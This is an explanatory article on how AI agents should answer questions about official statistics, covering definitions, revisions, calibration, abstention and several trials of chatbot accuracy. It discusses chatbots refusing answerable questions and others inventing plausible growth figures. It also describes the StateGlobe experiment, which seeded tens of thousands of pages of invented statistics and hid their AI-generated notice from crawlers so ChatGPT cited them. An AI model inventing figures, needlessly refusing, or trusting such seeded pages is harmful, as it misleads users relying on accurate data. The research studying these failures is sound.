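# How language model agents should answer questions about official statistics

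## What are official statistics, and what makes an answer about them honest?

Official statistics are figures that a government statistical agency or an international body publishes under its own quality and confidentiality rules. They cover subjects such as population, jobs, prices, incomes and trade. In the United States, the Census Bureau publishes the main figures on population and poverty, and the Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes those on employment and prices. Canada, Germany and France each have a central statistical office (Statistics Canada, Destatis and INSEE). Bodies such as the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, publish figures for many countries.

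More and more people now get official statistics from AI systems without ever opening an agency's tables. *AI-Ready Federal Statistical Data* (Hoppe, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025), a paper for the US agencies' committee on methodology, points out that these systems extract and combine public data differently from how an analyst would. This matters because answering even a simple question about a statistic usually requires a choice.

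### One question, several correct answers

The question "How many people in Flagstaff, Arizona, are poor?" has more than one correct answer. Flagstaff is a university city of about 76,000 people. Data USA's *Flagstaff, AZ*, a page that repackages census data, gives a poverty rate of 18.2%, or about 11,800 people. The rate matches the 2020–2024 release of the American Community Survey (ACS), a large survey that the Census Bureau runs all year round.

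Some of them come from the boundary. The city lies in Coconino County, where USAFacts, another site that draws on public data, reports a poverty rate of 16.8% and about 22,200 poor people, from the same survey and the same five years. "Flagstaff" is also the name of a census county division (part of a county defined for statistics) and of a metropolitan area. Census Reporter's *Flagstaff CCD, Coconino County, AZ* lists 102,243 residents for the division, and its *Flagstaff, AZ Metro Area* lists 144,472 for the metropolitan area. Someone who lives ten miles out of town and asks about "Flagstaff" could mean any of these.

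The year and the source matter too. The Census Bureau also estimates county poverty for single years with a statistical model, Small Area Income and Poverty Estimates (SAIPE). The model's 90% range for Coconino County in 2024 is 17,130 to 23,618 poor people, according to two series on FRED, the data site of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis: *90% Confidence Interval Lower Bound of Estimate of People of All Ages* and *90% Confidence Interval Upper Bound of Estimate of People of All Ages*. The survey's 22,200 falls inside that range, but it could have fallen outside it, because the survey figure describes five years and the model's describes one.

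According to the Census Bureau's *Persons in poverty, percent*, the poverty row in the Bureau's quick-reference table uses the Current Population Survey's annual supplement (CPS ASEC) for the nation, one-year ACS estimates for states, SAIPE for counties and five-year ACS estimates for towns. A reader who uses that row to compare Flagstaff, Coconino County, Arizona and the United States is therefore comparing figures from four different products. The choice of source can change the answer. The Congressional Research Service found that lists of "persistently" poor counties can differ by roughly 80 to 100 counties, depending on whether the compiler used the ACS or SAIPE and on how they rounded.

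A poverty rate also depends on who is counted. Flagstaff's 18.2% is a share of 64,600 people, not of all 76,445 residents, because the Census Bureau does not determine a poverty status for everyone. It leaves out people in college dormitories, military barracks and institutions such as prisons, according to its *Survey Data Collection and Methodology Considerations for Poverty Data*. Dividing the 11,800 poor people by the whole population gives a plausible but incorrect poverty rate of 15.4%.

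Students who rent in town do count, though, and many of them have little income of their own. The Census Bureau's *Small and Large College Towns See Higher Poverty Rates* (2018) recalculated 2012–2016 poverty rates without off-campus students. The rate fell significantly in 226 of the 3,943 places with more than 10,000 people, and in some areas it fell by ten percentage points or more. Flagstaff's fell by 7.8, according to *Poverty Rates Drop When Some College Students Excluded* (Estes, 2018). Estes writes "percent" but almost certainly means percentage points. People can reasonably disagree about whether a student with a part-time job and help from home is poor, but the official rate is based on a set definition of poverty.

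A U.S. poverty rate is based on one of two measures. The official measure compares a family's pretax money income with a national threshold (Bijou and Shrider, 2026, *Poverty in the United States*). The Supplemental Poverty Measure (SPM) also counts taxes and noncash benefits such as food assistance, subtracts necessary expenses such as medical costs, and adjusts for local housing costs. For 2025, the Congressional Research Service's *Poverty in the United States in 2025* (2026) reports an official rate of 10.2% and a supplemental rate of 13.1%. The difference is nearly ten million people, by a rough calculation from the report's population total.

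These problems are not limited to poverty statistics or to the United States. *Why the official statistics community needs StatGPT* (Tebrake, 2025), an IMF presentation, starts with a request for growth and inflation indicators for the G7 countries. The slides show twenty places to look, including Destatis, Eurostat, the OECD, the World Bank and two separate IMF datasets, and eleven indicators that might be what the person wants. Another example concerns government debt relative to the size of the economy. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* of October 2024 gives two correct figures, 123.256 for gross debt and 97.594 for net debt, but an AI tool had produced 117.1, which matches neither.

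### Counts, samples, records and models

Agencies make their figures in a few quite different ways.

A full count tries to reach everybody. The US census does this every ten years, most recently for April 1, 2020, but it asks little about each person and nothing about income. So nobody has ever counted the poor people of Flagstaff the way the Census Bureau counted its residents in 2020, and every current poverty figure for the city is an estimate.

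A sample survey asks more questions of fewer people. The ACS goes to about 3.5 million addresses a year and, according to the Census Bureau's *Understanding the 2024 American Community Survey 1-Year Estimates* (2025), covers more than 40 topics. The CPS ASEC, which supplies the official national poverty rate, reaches about 95,000 addresses. The Census Bureau publishes one-year ACS estimates for areas with at least 65,000 people and five-year estimates for all areas, down to groups of city blocks. Flagstaff is big enough to have both, so there is yet another correct answer to choose from. The one-year figure is more recent, but the five-year figure is based on far more responses.

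The two also come out on different dates. The Census Bureau (2026) has scheduled the 2025 one-year estimates for October 29, 2026, and expects to release the 2021–2025 five-year estimates in January 2027. So in December 2026, the newest five-year estimates will still be those for 2020–2024. A figure's vintage is the release or revision it comes from.

A count and a survey of the same place rarely agree exactly. The University of Arizona's *Tohono O odham Census Data* (2026) lists two total populations for the Tohono O'odham, a Native American nation: 9,561 from the 2020 census and 8,975 from the 2020–2024 American Community Survey (ACS), with a margin of error of 892. The census count falls within the ACS range of 8,083 to 9,867, so the two figures are compatible. They also cover different periods, one day for the census and five years for the ACS. According to the Census Bureau's *Statement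 on Differences Between 2020 Census and American Community Survey 1-Year Estimates* (2021), the pandemic also affected the two programs differently.

The ACS and the census can disagree much more about small groups within small places. The National Research Council's *Realizing the Potential of the American Community Survey* (2015) gives the example of Rayne, Louisiana, a town of 7,953, where the ACS estimated 437 women aged 35 to 39 and the census counted 258. The Census Bureau adjusts ACS totals to its official population estimates for some areas but not others. For areas without this adjustment, a Census Bureau handbook advises users to rely more on percentages and averages than on counts. The official population estimates are a separate annual product for July 1, and the Census Bureau's *which data set is right for me* describes them as neither a count nor a sample.

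Administrative records are the paperwork of government programs, such as tax returns and benefit payments. They can show how much a survey misses. The Congressional Research Service reports that, for 2025, the survey data behind the supplemental measure contained about $42.1 billion in food assistance from the SNAP program, while SNAP's own records showed about $95.8 billion. But records also leave people out, such as a poor family that never applied for SNAP.

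A model-based estimate combines several of these. SAIPE takes one-year ACS results and adds administrative records, population estimates and census data, so even counties too small for one-year ACS estimates get a single-year figure. According to the Census Bureau, SAIPE figures come out two years before the most comparable five-year ACS estimates and respond more to a good or bad year. But the reader has to trust the model as well as the data.

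### What a question can be about

Take the Tohono O'odham population again. "What was it in 2020?" has three possible targets.

One is the published figure, the number the agency released, including any errors. It is 9,561, which anyone with the table can confirm.

Another is the count that the Census Bureau holds confidentially. Before publishing the 2020 results, the Bureau added random noise to most figures below the level of the state, to protect the people in them. The total in its own files may therefore be slightly different from 9,561, and outsiders have no way to look. (For the ACS there is no confidential full count to ask about, only the answers of the people in the sample.)

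The last is the number of people who actually lived there on April 1, 2020. Nobody, including the Census Bureau, knows this number exactly.

An answer can thus be exact about the published figure and still uncertain about the real quantity. Most people who ask for a population probably want the published figure. But someone who asks whether poverty really fell in 2025 is asking about actual poverty, and the official rate, which fell, and the supplemental rate, which did not, are both only evidence of that.

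Several kinds of error separate a published figure from the real quantity:

- Sampling: a survey reaches only some addresses, and a different draw would have given a somewhat different figure.
- Non-response: people with low incomes answer less often, so survey estimates tend to understate poverty, as the Congressional Research Service's *Poverty in 2024* notes.
- Undercount: a census misses some people (and counts some others twice).
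- Revision: the agency later corrects or updates the figure.
- Disclosure avoidance: the agency changes, coarsens or withholds figures so that nobody can work out a person's confidential answers.

The margin of error beside an ACS figure covers sampling and nothing else on that list. The standard note on ACS tables, which ArcticStat (2026) reposts, gives the confidence level as 90% and ties the margin to sampling variability. A margin of "±892" is therefore the minimum uncertainty about a population, though it is easy to read as the total.

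Revision deserves a closer look, because it can catch an AI system that did everything else right. In July 2026, as the Census Bureau (2026) announced, the Bureau of Labor Statistics discovered errors in the thresholds that it produces for the supplemental measure. The corrected rates, in *Revising Supplemental Poverty Measure Estimates from 2019 to 2024* (2026), are 0.1 to 0.3 percentage points lower for 2019 to 2023 and slightly higher for 2024, at 13.0% where the original was 12.9%. These are tiny changes. But the Census Bureau's *Poverty in the United States* report for 2024 is still online with its original supplemental estimates and a note about the correction. A system could open the agency's own report, copy the supplemental rate faithfully, and pass on a superseded number. (The official rate for 2024 also comes in two versions, 10.6% in that report and 10.7% in the Congressional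 Research Service's report of November 2026.)

Full census counts can be revised too. Tompkins County's *Standard Census Data* reports that, after a challenge from the New York county, the Census Bureau revised its 2000 populations for the City of Ithaca and two neighbors to correct the location of university housing. Carolina Demography (2022), a university research group, was asked whether a particular 2020 census file was the official final population. It answered that "there's no such thing as a final file" and that states differ in what they treat as official.

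### What an honest answer contains

An agent is a language model that can take steps before it answers, such as searching, querying a database or running code. A model without such tools can only reproduce figures from its training, and cannot check whether they have since been corrected. An agent can get the figure from an outside source instead. *Responsible AI in Official Statistics with Cantabular* (2026) describes a design in which the language model only translates a person's question into a formal query, and an established statistical system does all the calculation.

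Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct. If an agent gives a hundred answers with 90% confidence, about ninety of them should be correct. For official statistics, this makes sense only once it is clear whether the confidence applies to the published figure or the true value. An agent that has just read 18.2% in the ACS table can be nearly certain of the published figure, but should be far less certain that the true rate in Flagstaff lies between 18.1% and 18.3%.

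Abstention means declining to give a figure and explaining why. Suppose someone wants Flagstaff's supplemental poverty rate. The annual poverty report has supplemental rates for states but not for towns. An agent that finds no published figure should say so, explain why, and perhaps offer the city's official rate or Arizona's supplemental one. It should not estimate the figure by adding three points, which is about the national gap between the two measures, to the city's official rate of 18.2%.

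An honest answer gives the figure for the right place, period and definition. It names the source and the vintage. It expresses as much uncertainty as there is, and about the right target. It labels any derived figure, one that the agent calculated and no agency released, as the agent's own work. It contains no invented numbers. For Flagstaff, one sentence nearly meets these requirements: in the 2020–2024 ACS, 18.2% of people in the city were below the official poverty line, a figure that excludes students in dormitories but includes students who rent.

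This standard applies only to the answer, because a reader can check a figure against a table. Honesty usually means saying what one believes, but a reader cannot inspect what a language model believes, if it believes anything. Whether an answer meets the standard also depends on the date. A supplemental rate of 12.9% for 2024, given with its source, was an honest answer in June 2026 but was out of date by December.

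Hedging where there is no real doubt breaks the same standard. If an agent reports that the 2020 census count for the Tohono O'odham was "around 9,500, though this may not be accurate", it withholds an exact figure it could have given, and the reader may trust a worse source instead. A warning is useful on the ACS figure, because its margin of error is about a tenth of the estimate. A similar warning on the ACS total for the whole country, 334,922,499, would only distract. Tebrake worries that users of general-purpose AI tools will ignore the disclaimer because the results look plausible. Users have little reason to heed a disclaimer that appears under every answer, right or wrong.

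## How often do chatbots get official figures wrong?

Chatbots often get official figures wrong, but how often depends on the question, the product and the day. When IMF staff asked ChatGPT for growth rates, between 14% and 34% of the results were correct. In a British trial, two of fifteen recorded attempts at one question about GDP were fully correct. A fact-checking charity, by contrast, got accurate answers to many of its questions. These tests are too small and too different to average into one error rate, and are more useful as evidence of how the errors arise.

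### Growth rates for the G7

In *StatGPT*, Tebrake, Boukherouaa and colleagues (2026) tested whether ChatGPT could reproduce a table that the IMF had already published. The economics blog Conversable Economist quotes the set-up and results. The team entered the same prompt 25 times, asking for a data file of the G7 countries' growth rates from 2018 to 2025, taken from the latest *World Economic Outlook*. They entered it ten times in a single conversation, ten times in separate new conversations, and five times in one conversation into which they had loaded the latest *Outlook*.

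ChatGPT was correct 34% of the time in the single conversation, 17% in the separate conversations and 14% with the document loaded.

The team almost certainly calculated these percentages from individual growth rates rather than whole tables. Ten tables, each marked right or wrong, could score 30% or 40% but not 34%, and five tables could not score 14%. The prompt calls for 56 growth rates (seven countries over eight years), so if this reading is right, about 95 of the 560 growth rates from the separate conversations were correct. Such a table is useless, because readers can't tell from it which sixth of the figures is correct.

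The score also depends on how strict the comparison was. The IMF's database gives figures to three decimal places, so an exact match would reject a rounded answer that most people would accept. The IMF also revises its estimates from one issue to the next, so a growth rate it published in the previous issue counts as wrong here. Some of the failures may therefore have been near misses, which would fit the paper's description of the wrong figures as "dangerously 'reasonable'".

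It is odd that the score was lowest when the source document was already loaded. Chance is one explanation. All five of those runs took place in one conversation, where an early misreading can carry over into every later answer, so the gap between 14% and 17% means very little. (The 34% comes from a single conversation too, and may just have been a lucky one.)

The document's format is another. The *Outlook* is a long report for human readers, with several kinds of growth figure, including annual rates, rates from one fourth quarter to the next, and changes since the last forecast. A commentary on the IMF paper, Data Stewards' *StatGPT and the Fourth Wave of Open Data*, points out that static tables and spreadsheets make it harder for AI systems to retrieve the right value. When software converts a printed table to plain text, it can easily separate a number from its row and column labels.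 The printed figures are also rounded, so a correctly copied number might still not exactly match the database.

### British growth in 1973

The Market Research Society's *Inaccuracies of Generative AI based Search tools for extracting data* (2025) covers more products but only one question. On June 4 and 5, 2025, two data science consultants, Jaan Nellis and Peter Furness, asked a range of chatbots and search tools for the UK's percentage change in GDP in each quarter of 1973. They chose an old year because they assumed that only a few specialist websites would have the figures. The correct answer was on a page of the Office for National Statistics (ONS), the UK's statistical agency.

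| Source of the answer | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ONS, published figures | 4.9% | 0.2% | −0.9% | −0.4% |
| Google Gemini | 4.9% | 0.2% | −0.9% | −0.4% |
| Microsoft Copilot, first run | 5.3% | 0.5% | −0.7% | −0.1% |
| Microsoft Copilot, second run | 4.9% | 0.2% | −0.9% | −0.4% |
| ChatGPT, first run | 5.0% | 0.1% | −0.9% | −0.4% |
| Google's search summary | 9.6% | 6.5% | 3.4% or 5.8% | 13.2% or 3.7% |
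| Perplexity | 1.7% | 2.2% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| DeepSeek, online | 1.2% | 1.0% | 0.5% | −0.6% |
| Duck.ai (GPT-4o mini) | 0.6% | 0.8% | 0.5% | −0.2% |
| Llama 3.1 without web access, first run | 0.5% | −0.4% | −0.7% | 0.6% |
| Llama 3.1 without web access, second run | −1.5% | 0.8% | 1.9% | −0.9% |

Apart from Google's, nearly all of these figures are plausible growth rates for a rich country, so someone who did not already know the answer would have no reason to prefer Gemini's row to Perplexity's.

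DuckDuckGo's search assistant and Claude both declined to give figures. The first source Claude listed was the correct ONS page, but that page can show annual or quarterly data, and Claude had apparently reached the annual view. On a later day, ChatGPT also declined, and explained how to calculate the changes from data that the user would have to find. A refusal doesn't mislead anyone, but in this case the ONS had published the figure and Claude had almost found it.

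A chatbot's answer to one deliberately obscure question is weak evidence of how well chatbots answer questions about last month's unemployment rate. In the Market Research Society report, Nellis and Furness expect models to get common questions right more often than not and to do worse on harder ones, though their trial did not test this.

### Different answers on different days

With the same prompt, Copilot was wrong on its first run and right on its second. Perplexity gave a different answer every time. A test that asks each question only once can't show whether a tool is consistently right.

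*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, is a better guide to this problem because the charity's staff asked leading AI models the same questions every day for ten weeks. They scored the answers for factual accuracy, transparency about sources and uncertainty, timeliness, consistency and "civic responsibility" (roughly, balance on questions that matter to democracy). For the first report, they annotated by hand several chatbots' repeated answers to 22 questions.

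The chatbots did better than the other two tests would suggest. They answered many of the questions accurately and reliably, and none repeated the core misinformation around the most sensitive topics. But some presented outdated information as current, or missed that a policy or figure had changed. Several gave a single answer when the correct one differs between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which is the same mistake as giving one poverty rate for "Flagstaff" without saying which Flagstaff. The chatbots were also clearly inconsistent in a handful of cases, and in one case a model abandoned a coherent answer.

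Full Fact's questions range from simple facts to voter ID and asylum support, so the benchmark is only partly about statistics. Many of the answers probably appear in plain words on many websites, unlike the figure for the UK's growth in the second quarter of 1973.

### Where the errors come from

A language model without web access has to rely on recall. It generates text by repeatedly predicting the next word or part of a word. If a figure appears thousands of times in the training text, the right digits are by far the most likely continuation. But many continuations are about equally likely when the figure rarely appears, and the model still produces one of them. When Nellis and Furness ran Llama 3.1 four times without web access, its figure for the fourth quarter of 1973 ranged from −0.9% to 3.6%.

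They also ran a small DeepSeek model offline, and its written reasoning shows how a plausible figure can come about. The reasoning starts from a vague recollection that the British economy grew by 5–6% that year. It then lists quarterly changes of 2%, 0.5%, 3% and −1%, and wrongly gives their total as about 6%. After several more attempts, the model gave 4%, 3%, 5% and −2%, labeled them as hypothetical and recommended the ONS. The label makes this answer more honest than most of those in the table, but someone who copies only the numbers will lose the label.

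*Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, 2025) studied recall more systematically, testing whether models have absorbed the statistics of real populations from their training text, as OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman suggested in 2024. The benchmark uses ten large US datasets, including the American Community Survey and official data on health, occupations and arrests.

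In one of its formats, testers ask a model whether a person aged 16 has ever used marijuana, and allow only "yes" or "no". If the model's weights are public, they read off the probability it assigns to each answer. If not, they ask many times and count the answers. They compare the model's split between yes and no with the split in the national drug survey. Models performed poorly overall.

This format can make an accurate model look wrong. If a fifth of 16-year-olds have used marijuana, the best guess about any one of them is "no", so a model with the correct rate might answer "no" every time and appear to put the rate at zero. The benchmark also elicits answers in a second way, so its result does not depend on this format alone. But it still measures something slightly different from how well a model answers the question a user of official statistics would ask, such as "what share of 16-year-olds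 have used marijuana?"

The mathematics behind the benchmark is still relevant to small places and groups, because each added characteristic multiplies the number of groups. Many articles repeat the national diabetes rate. But the rate for 45-year-old women who don't smoke and have a body mass index of 29 (an example from the paper) is one of many thousands, and few people have ever written it down, so a model may have no training text to recall it from.

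Most chatbots now search the web first and generate an answer from the pages they find, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. They then have to choose the right page instead of recalling the figure. In the British trial, the right ONS page was often among those a tool had found, but not always near the top. Other sites quoted the same statistic second-hand. The House of Lords website, for instance, had figures that differed from the current ONS ones, probably because they predated a revision. Data Stewards describe a general problem in which copies of a dataset spread across platforms until users can no longer tell who produced it or whether it is up to date.

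A chatbot that uses the agency's own website can still give outdated figures. ChatGPT's answer for 1973 was off by 0.1 percentage points in each of the first two quarters. The testers traced the errors to an ONS page whose data ended in 2018, which ChatGPT had copied accurately. The ONS had since revised both quarters but left the old page online at nearly the same web address.

Nellis said in Research Live's *Generative AI models mostly inaccurate when sourcing statistical data, finds trial* that old web pages were the main cause of the errors. Old pages explain ChatGPT's answer exactly and may explain Copilot's first one. They can't explain the errors of models that ran offline, and they explain Perplexity's error poorly, since a small revision does not turn a fall of 0.9% into a rise of 1.2%.

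Google's search summary probably made a different kind of mistake by using the wrong series. One of its two figures for the fourth quarter was 3.7%. Compounding the four ONS rates (1.049 × 1.002 × 0.991 × 0.996) gives 1.037, so the economy was 3.7% larger at the end of 1973 than a year before. The summary had most likely found growth compared with the same quarter of the previous year, but the testers wanted growth compared with the previous quarter. Both measures are standard, and the prompt did not clearly rule out either. Nellis admitted afterwards that the question was more complicated than they had expected, because "there are lots of different GDPs".

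This kind of error is hard to catch because the number is real. One example from Data Stewards is a system that treats "inflation" as whichever price index is easiest to find.

### Fifty thousand pages of invented statistics

In all of these cases, a correct official figure existed. The web also contains statistics that nobody measured. In March 2026, Metehan Yesilyurt put tens of thousands of pages of such statistics online to see what AI systems would do with them. Yesilyurt works for Peec AI, a company that helps businesses appear in chatbots' answers.

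*I Built a 60,000-Page AI Website for $10* (Yesilyurt, 2026) describes the creation of StateGlobe, a site that imitated the commercial statistics portal Statista. A script combined 300 topics in marketing and web technology with 200 countries, and prompted one of OpenAI's cheapest models for 2026 projections based on industry trends for each combination. Each page had five "key statistics", three paragraphs of analysis and two frequently asked questions. Generating 60,000 pages took less than half an hour and cost less than $10. Later accounts give figures of about 50,000 pages and $50, with another 15,000 list articles added afterwards.

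OpenAI's web crawler found the new site within minutes and made more than 29,000 requests in the first twelve hours. During one three-hour period it made over 5,200 requests, while Google's main crawler made 11.

The homepage carried a notice that the content was AI-generated. Yesilyurt encoded the notice so that it appeared in a person's browser but not in the text that crawlers read, because OpenAI's crawler might otherwise have used it to discount the site. ChatGPT never received the warning, so the experiment does not show whether it would ignore a clear one.

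Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Erfundene Zahlen, und ChatGPT zitierte sie* that Google indexed almost all of StateGlobe's site within a week, but after two updates to Google's search system the pages nearly disappeared from its results. ChatGPT kept using the pages, opening them about 72,000 times over 30 days in autumn 2026 while answering users. More than 330 other domains linked to the site, including those of Shopify and DHL.

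The figures also reached people who had never heard of StateGlobe. In Journal du Net's *Mon expérience GEO s'est échappée du bac à sable* (2026), Yesilyurt reports that they appeared in an investment research note from Qatar's largest financial group, an academic article, an Indian business publication and a report by a Canadian influencer community. Yesilyurt calls the process "citation laundering". A chatbot repeats an invented figure with a source and a year, someone copies it into a report, and the next reader cites the report. The figure seems more credible each time, although nobody has checked it.

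Cornelißen lists several good reasons for caution about these results. Peec AI earns its money from companies that want to appear in AI answers, and Yesilyurt's article about the experiment ends with advice on how to do so. The measurements come from Yesilyurt's own tools, and outsiders can't check them. Yesilyurt studied only ChatGPT and did not name the academic article or the financial group. Finally, 72,000 is the number of times ChatGPT opened a page, not the number of times it repeated a false figure.

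The subject also matters. StateGlobe often had little competition because no statistical agency publishes figures on search-engine budgets in Brazil. An invented poverty rate for Flagstaff would compete with the Census Bureau and the many sites that repeat its data, and the experiment does not show which figure ChatGPT would use. It does show that ChatGPT can treat a page as a statistical source even when the page has no data behind it.

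The Pew Research Center ran an AI detector on a random sample of 10,000 English-language web pages from July 2026 and found significant signs of AI authorship in 10% of them. According to Search Engine Journal, Pew's six-month average was 9.35% for .com addresses and 0.76% for .gov addresses. This difference gives an agent one more reason to prefer an agency's own website, although detectors make mistakes and a page written by AI is not necessarily false.

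### Who ran the tests, and when

The IMF has an interest in this result, because the paper that reports ChatGPT's failures presents the IMF's own tool, StatGPT, as the remedy. The IMF worked with the software company EPAM to build StatGPT, which turns a question into a query to an agency's database. Tebrake and colleagues, who wrote the paper, thank EPAM staff for technical expertise and support.

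EPAM's connection to the British trial is looser. EPAM promotes the trial's findings next to a description of StatGPT in its *Market Research Society Report*. The trial's report recommends connecting StatGPT to British data sources "as a matter of urgency", after discussions with the team that develops it. But neither Nellis nor Furness lists EPAM as an employer or client, and there is no sign that the company took part in the trial. The trial's report has no funding statement. Its authors had seen demonstrations of StatGPT but had not tested it, so the trial is not evidence that StatGPT does better. Nellis later called StatGPT "a solution" and not necessarily the solution.

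These interests are a reason to want independent replication, but not to dismiss the results. Both prompts are public, and anyone can compare the answers with the published tables.

The age of the tests is a bigger problem. The British trial dates from June 2025 and the IMF published its results in March 2026, so neither covers the leading models of late 2026. Both mostly report results under product names such as "ChatGPT" and "Copilot", and companies change the models behind these products without notice. Some of the faults may already be gone. When Nellis and Furness checked again in September 2025, Google's chatbot and its search summary agreed, though they had not in June.

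The 17% is therefore not a current error rate, and a newer model could do far better. Repeating the test would take little effort. Researchers would need to run the same IMF prompt in 25 separate conversations, record the model's version, and publish their rule for scoring each growth rate.

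## When should an agent answer, look up, ask or abstain?

An agent that can reach an agency's database should look up almost every official figure, because checking takes little effort and a wrong figure can do a lot of harm. It should answer from memory only when it almost certainly knows the figure. If a question has several readings that lead to different figures, the agent can choose one and say which it chose, or ask the user which one they mean. It should abstain if nobody has published the figure, or if it can't look the figure up and doesn't reliably remember it.

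In the British GDP trial, Perplexity gave wrong growth rates, and Claude declined to answer although it had listed the right page. These opposite mistakes can be weighed against each other with simple arithmetic.

### What an answer is worth

Suppose a right answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses c points, and abstaining earns nothing. If the agent has a probability p of being right, its answer is worth, on average,

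p − c(1 − p).

This is above zero only when p is greater than c/(1 + c). If c is 1, the agent should answer whenever it is more likely to be right than wrong. If c is 3, it needs to be more than 75% sure, and if c is 9, more than 90%. If c is 0, it should always guess, since a guess might be right and costs nothing. Most benchmarks reward guessing in this way, as Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, point out. Their own test of factual knowledge sets the penalty at 1. (Developers can also use such a score as a reward in training.)

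Suppose c is 3 and the agent's memory of a figure is right 60% of the time. Answering from memory is worth 0.6 − 1.2 = −0.6, so abstaining would be better. But suppose the agent can also query a database that gives the right figure 95% of the time, and the query takes time and money worth 0.1 points. Querying is then worth 0.95 − 0.15 − 0.1 = 0.70, so the agent should query.

With these numbers, answering from memory is better than querying only if memory is right more than 92.5% of the time. Between 75% and 92.5%, it is better than abstaining but worse than querying. If the other numbers stayed the same, a query that was right less than 77.5% of the time would be worse than abstaining.

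An agent also does better if it can tell when a query has gone wrong, for instance because the returned table covers the wrong year. If it notices four out of five bad results and abstains on those, only 1% of its answers are wrong, and the value of querying rises from 0.70 to 0.82.

In practice the agent has to estimate p, and overestimating it loses more points here than underestimating it. An agent that skips the query and answers from a memory that is 60% likely to be right loses 1.3 points, while one that checks a figure it was certain to get right loses only 0.3.

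The most doubtful assumption is that abstaining is worth zero. Someone who gets no answer may well look elsewhere. If they find and believe a page that has a 50% chance of being right, the result is worth −1 on average, which is worse than the −0.6 for the agent's own guess. If the user is certain to take a figure from somewhere, the size of the penalty doesn't matter, and the agent should answer whenever its figure is more likely to be right than the one the user would otherwise find.

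Invented statistics like StateGlobe's show how bad that alternative can be, so this is a serious argument against overcautious agents, but it applies mainly to refusals that don't point to another source. An agent that declines and links to the statistical agency's own table sends the user to a better source than its memory. Jackson and colleagues do not track what users do after a refusal, so their test can't show how often users end up with something worse.

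### Six kinds of question

An agent can answer from memory when a figure is well known and final. For example, if someone asks how many people the 2020 US census counted, it can say, "About 331 million, as of April 1, 2020." Rounding makes this safer, because the agent is more likely to get the first three digits right than all nine. If the user needs the exact count, the agent should look it up.

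An agent should look up any figure that agencies revise, even if the model seems to recall it reliably. The model's training data may contain the old figure hundreds of times and not include the correction, so reliable recall doesn't show that the figure is current. If a user asks for the US supplemental poverty rate in 2024, the agent should say, "13.0%, according to the Census Bureau's 2026 correction. The original report gave 12.9%."

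When a question is ambiguous, the agent can often answer the likely interpretations instead of asking which one the user meant. If a user asks for the poverty rate in "Flagstaff", it could reply: "In the city of Flagstaff, 18.2% of people were below the official poverty line in the 2020–2024 American Community Survey. In Coconino County as a whole, it was 16.8%." Reading both figures takes the user less time than answering a question about boundaries.

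The agent should state which reading it used, even when that reading is much more likely than the others. Suppose 90% of people who ask about Flagstaff mean the city, and the query and penalty are the same as before. An answer that doesn't mention the city is worth 0.32. If the answer names the city, people who meant the county can see that the figure isn't the one they wanted. Counting those cases as zero instead of as errors raises the value to about 0.6.

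Asking is better when a question has too many possible meanings to list, or when the agent lacks a detail that only the user has. The request for G7 growth and inflation indicators had eleven possible meanings, and a reply with all eleven would be hard to use. The agent could narrow the request by asking, "Do you want growth for the whole year, or for each quarter compared with the one before?" A question about "my county" is clear, but the agent still needs the county's name.

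Xie, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *EARS*, built these distinctions into a business-data assistant at the e-commerce company Shopify. In that system, a coordinating model passes requests to smaller models that write database queries. The team trained the smaller models to hand a request back, with a reason, in four situations:

- The request has several materially different meanings.
- It lacks a necessary detail.
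- The tool can't do what the user wants.
- A different tool should handle it.

An agent's reason for not answering determines what happens next. For example, a missing detail calls for a question to the user, but a request sent to the wrong tool only needs rerouting. The share of responses that passed the team's checks rose from 68.5% to 78.9%. But 3,524 of the 4,000 test requests were answerable, so the overall score doesn't show how much of the gain came from better abstention.

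A question can also rest on a false premise, such as "Why did the supplemental poverty rate fall in 2025?" An agent should correct the premise first: "The supplemental rate did not fall. It was 13.1% in 2025 and 13.0% in 2024. The official rate did fall, to 10.2%." The last sentence helps a user who has confused the two measures. This kind of question is easy to get wrong because it doesn't ask for a number. An agent that looks up figures only when asked for them could give plausible reasons for a fall that didn't happen.

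If nobody collects a figure, the agent should abstain and explain why. Asked how much Brazilian companies spend on search-engine marketing, it could say, "No statistical agency publishes this figure. Some websites give one, but they don't explain how it was measured." If an agency has the figure but withholds or delays it, the agent should give that as the reason instead.

Forecasts are easy to mistake for results. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook* contains both, and a database may return them as plain numbers in the same series. If someone asks in early December 2026 how much Canada's economy grew in 2026, an honest reply would begin, "Statistics Canada has no figure for 2026 yet, because the year isn't over." The agent can then add the IMF's forecast, labelled as a forecast and with its publication date. Past years need the same care, because an old forecast can stay online long after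 the agency has published the actual figure.

### When is a caveat enough?

A caveat is enough when the agent has a real published figure and can say what limits it. One way to check is to imagine that the reader copies the number without the caveat. The survey estimate of 8,975 people for the Tohono O'odham is less informative without its margin of error, but it is still the Census Bureau's estimate. If the agent made up "21.4%, though this may not be exact", the reader would be copying an invented statistic.

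An agent that can't look anything up can sometimes give a range instead of a single figure or no answer. It could say that a city's poverty rate is "probably between 15% and 25%, from memory", and name the survey that has the exact rate. A wide range can be right often enough to pass the threshold even when no single figure would. The agent shouldn't add a decimal place it doesn't remember.

Jackson and colleagues grade imprecise answers less harshly than wrong ones. One of their questions asks for the heat content of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The right answer is 24.8. They grade "25" as partially correct and "28.0" as incorrect, and only the incorrect answer loses points.

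An agent should abstain if no published figure exists, or if it has neither a source nor a memory it has good reason to trust. In either case, an answer would be dishonest even with a caveat. Ideally, the agent should also give the closest figure that a statistical agency does publish.

### How well do models abstain?

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is one of the broadest tests of whether models decline to answer when they should. The team, at Meta, selected 17 of 82 existing datasets and made three more by deleting necessary information from math and science problems. The benchmark includes more than 35,000 unanswerable questions, along with answerable ones to test whether models abstain too much.

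The questions fall into six groups: unknown answers, false premises, answers that may have changed since training, matters of opinion, missing context and unclear intent. Most of these groups have a counterpart in official statistics. The main score is the share of unanswerable questions on which a model abstains. Another language model judges whether each response abstains, and it agreed with human annotators on 88% of a sample.

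Models did well on questions whose answers are unknown but struggled with the other groups. Model size made almost no difference, and the versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters abstained about equally well.

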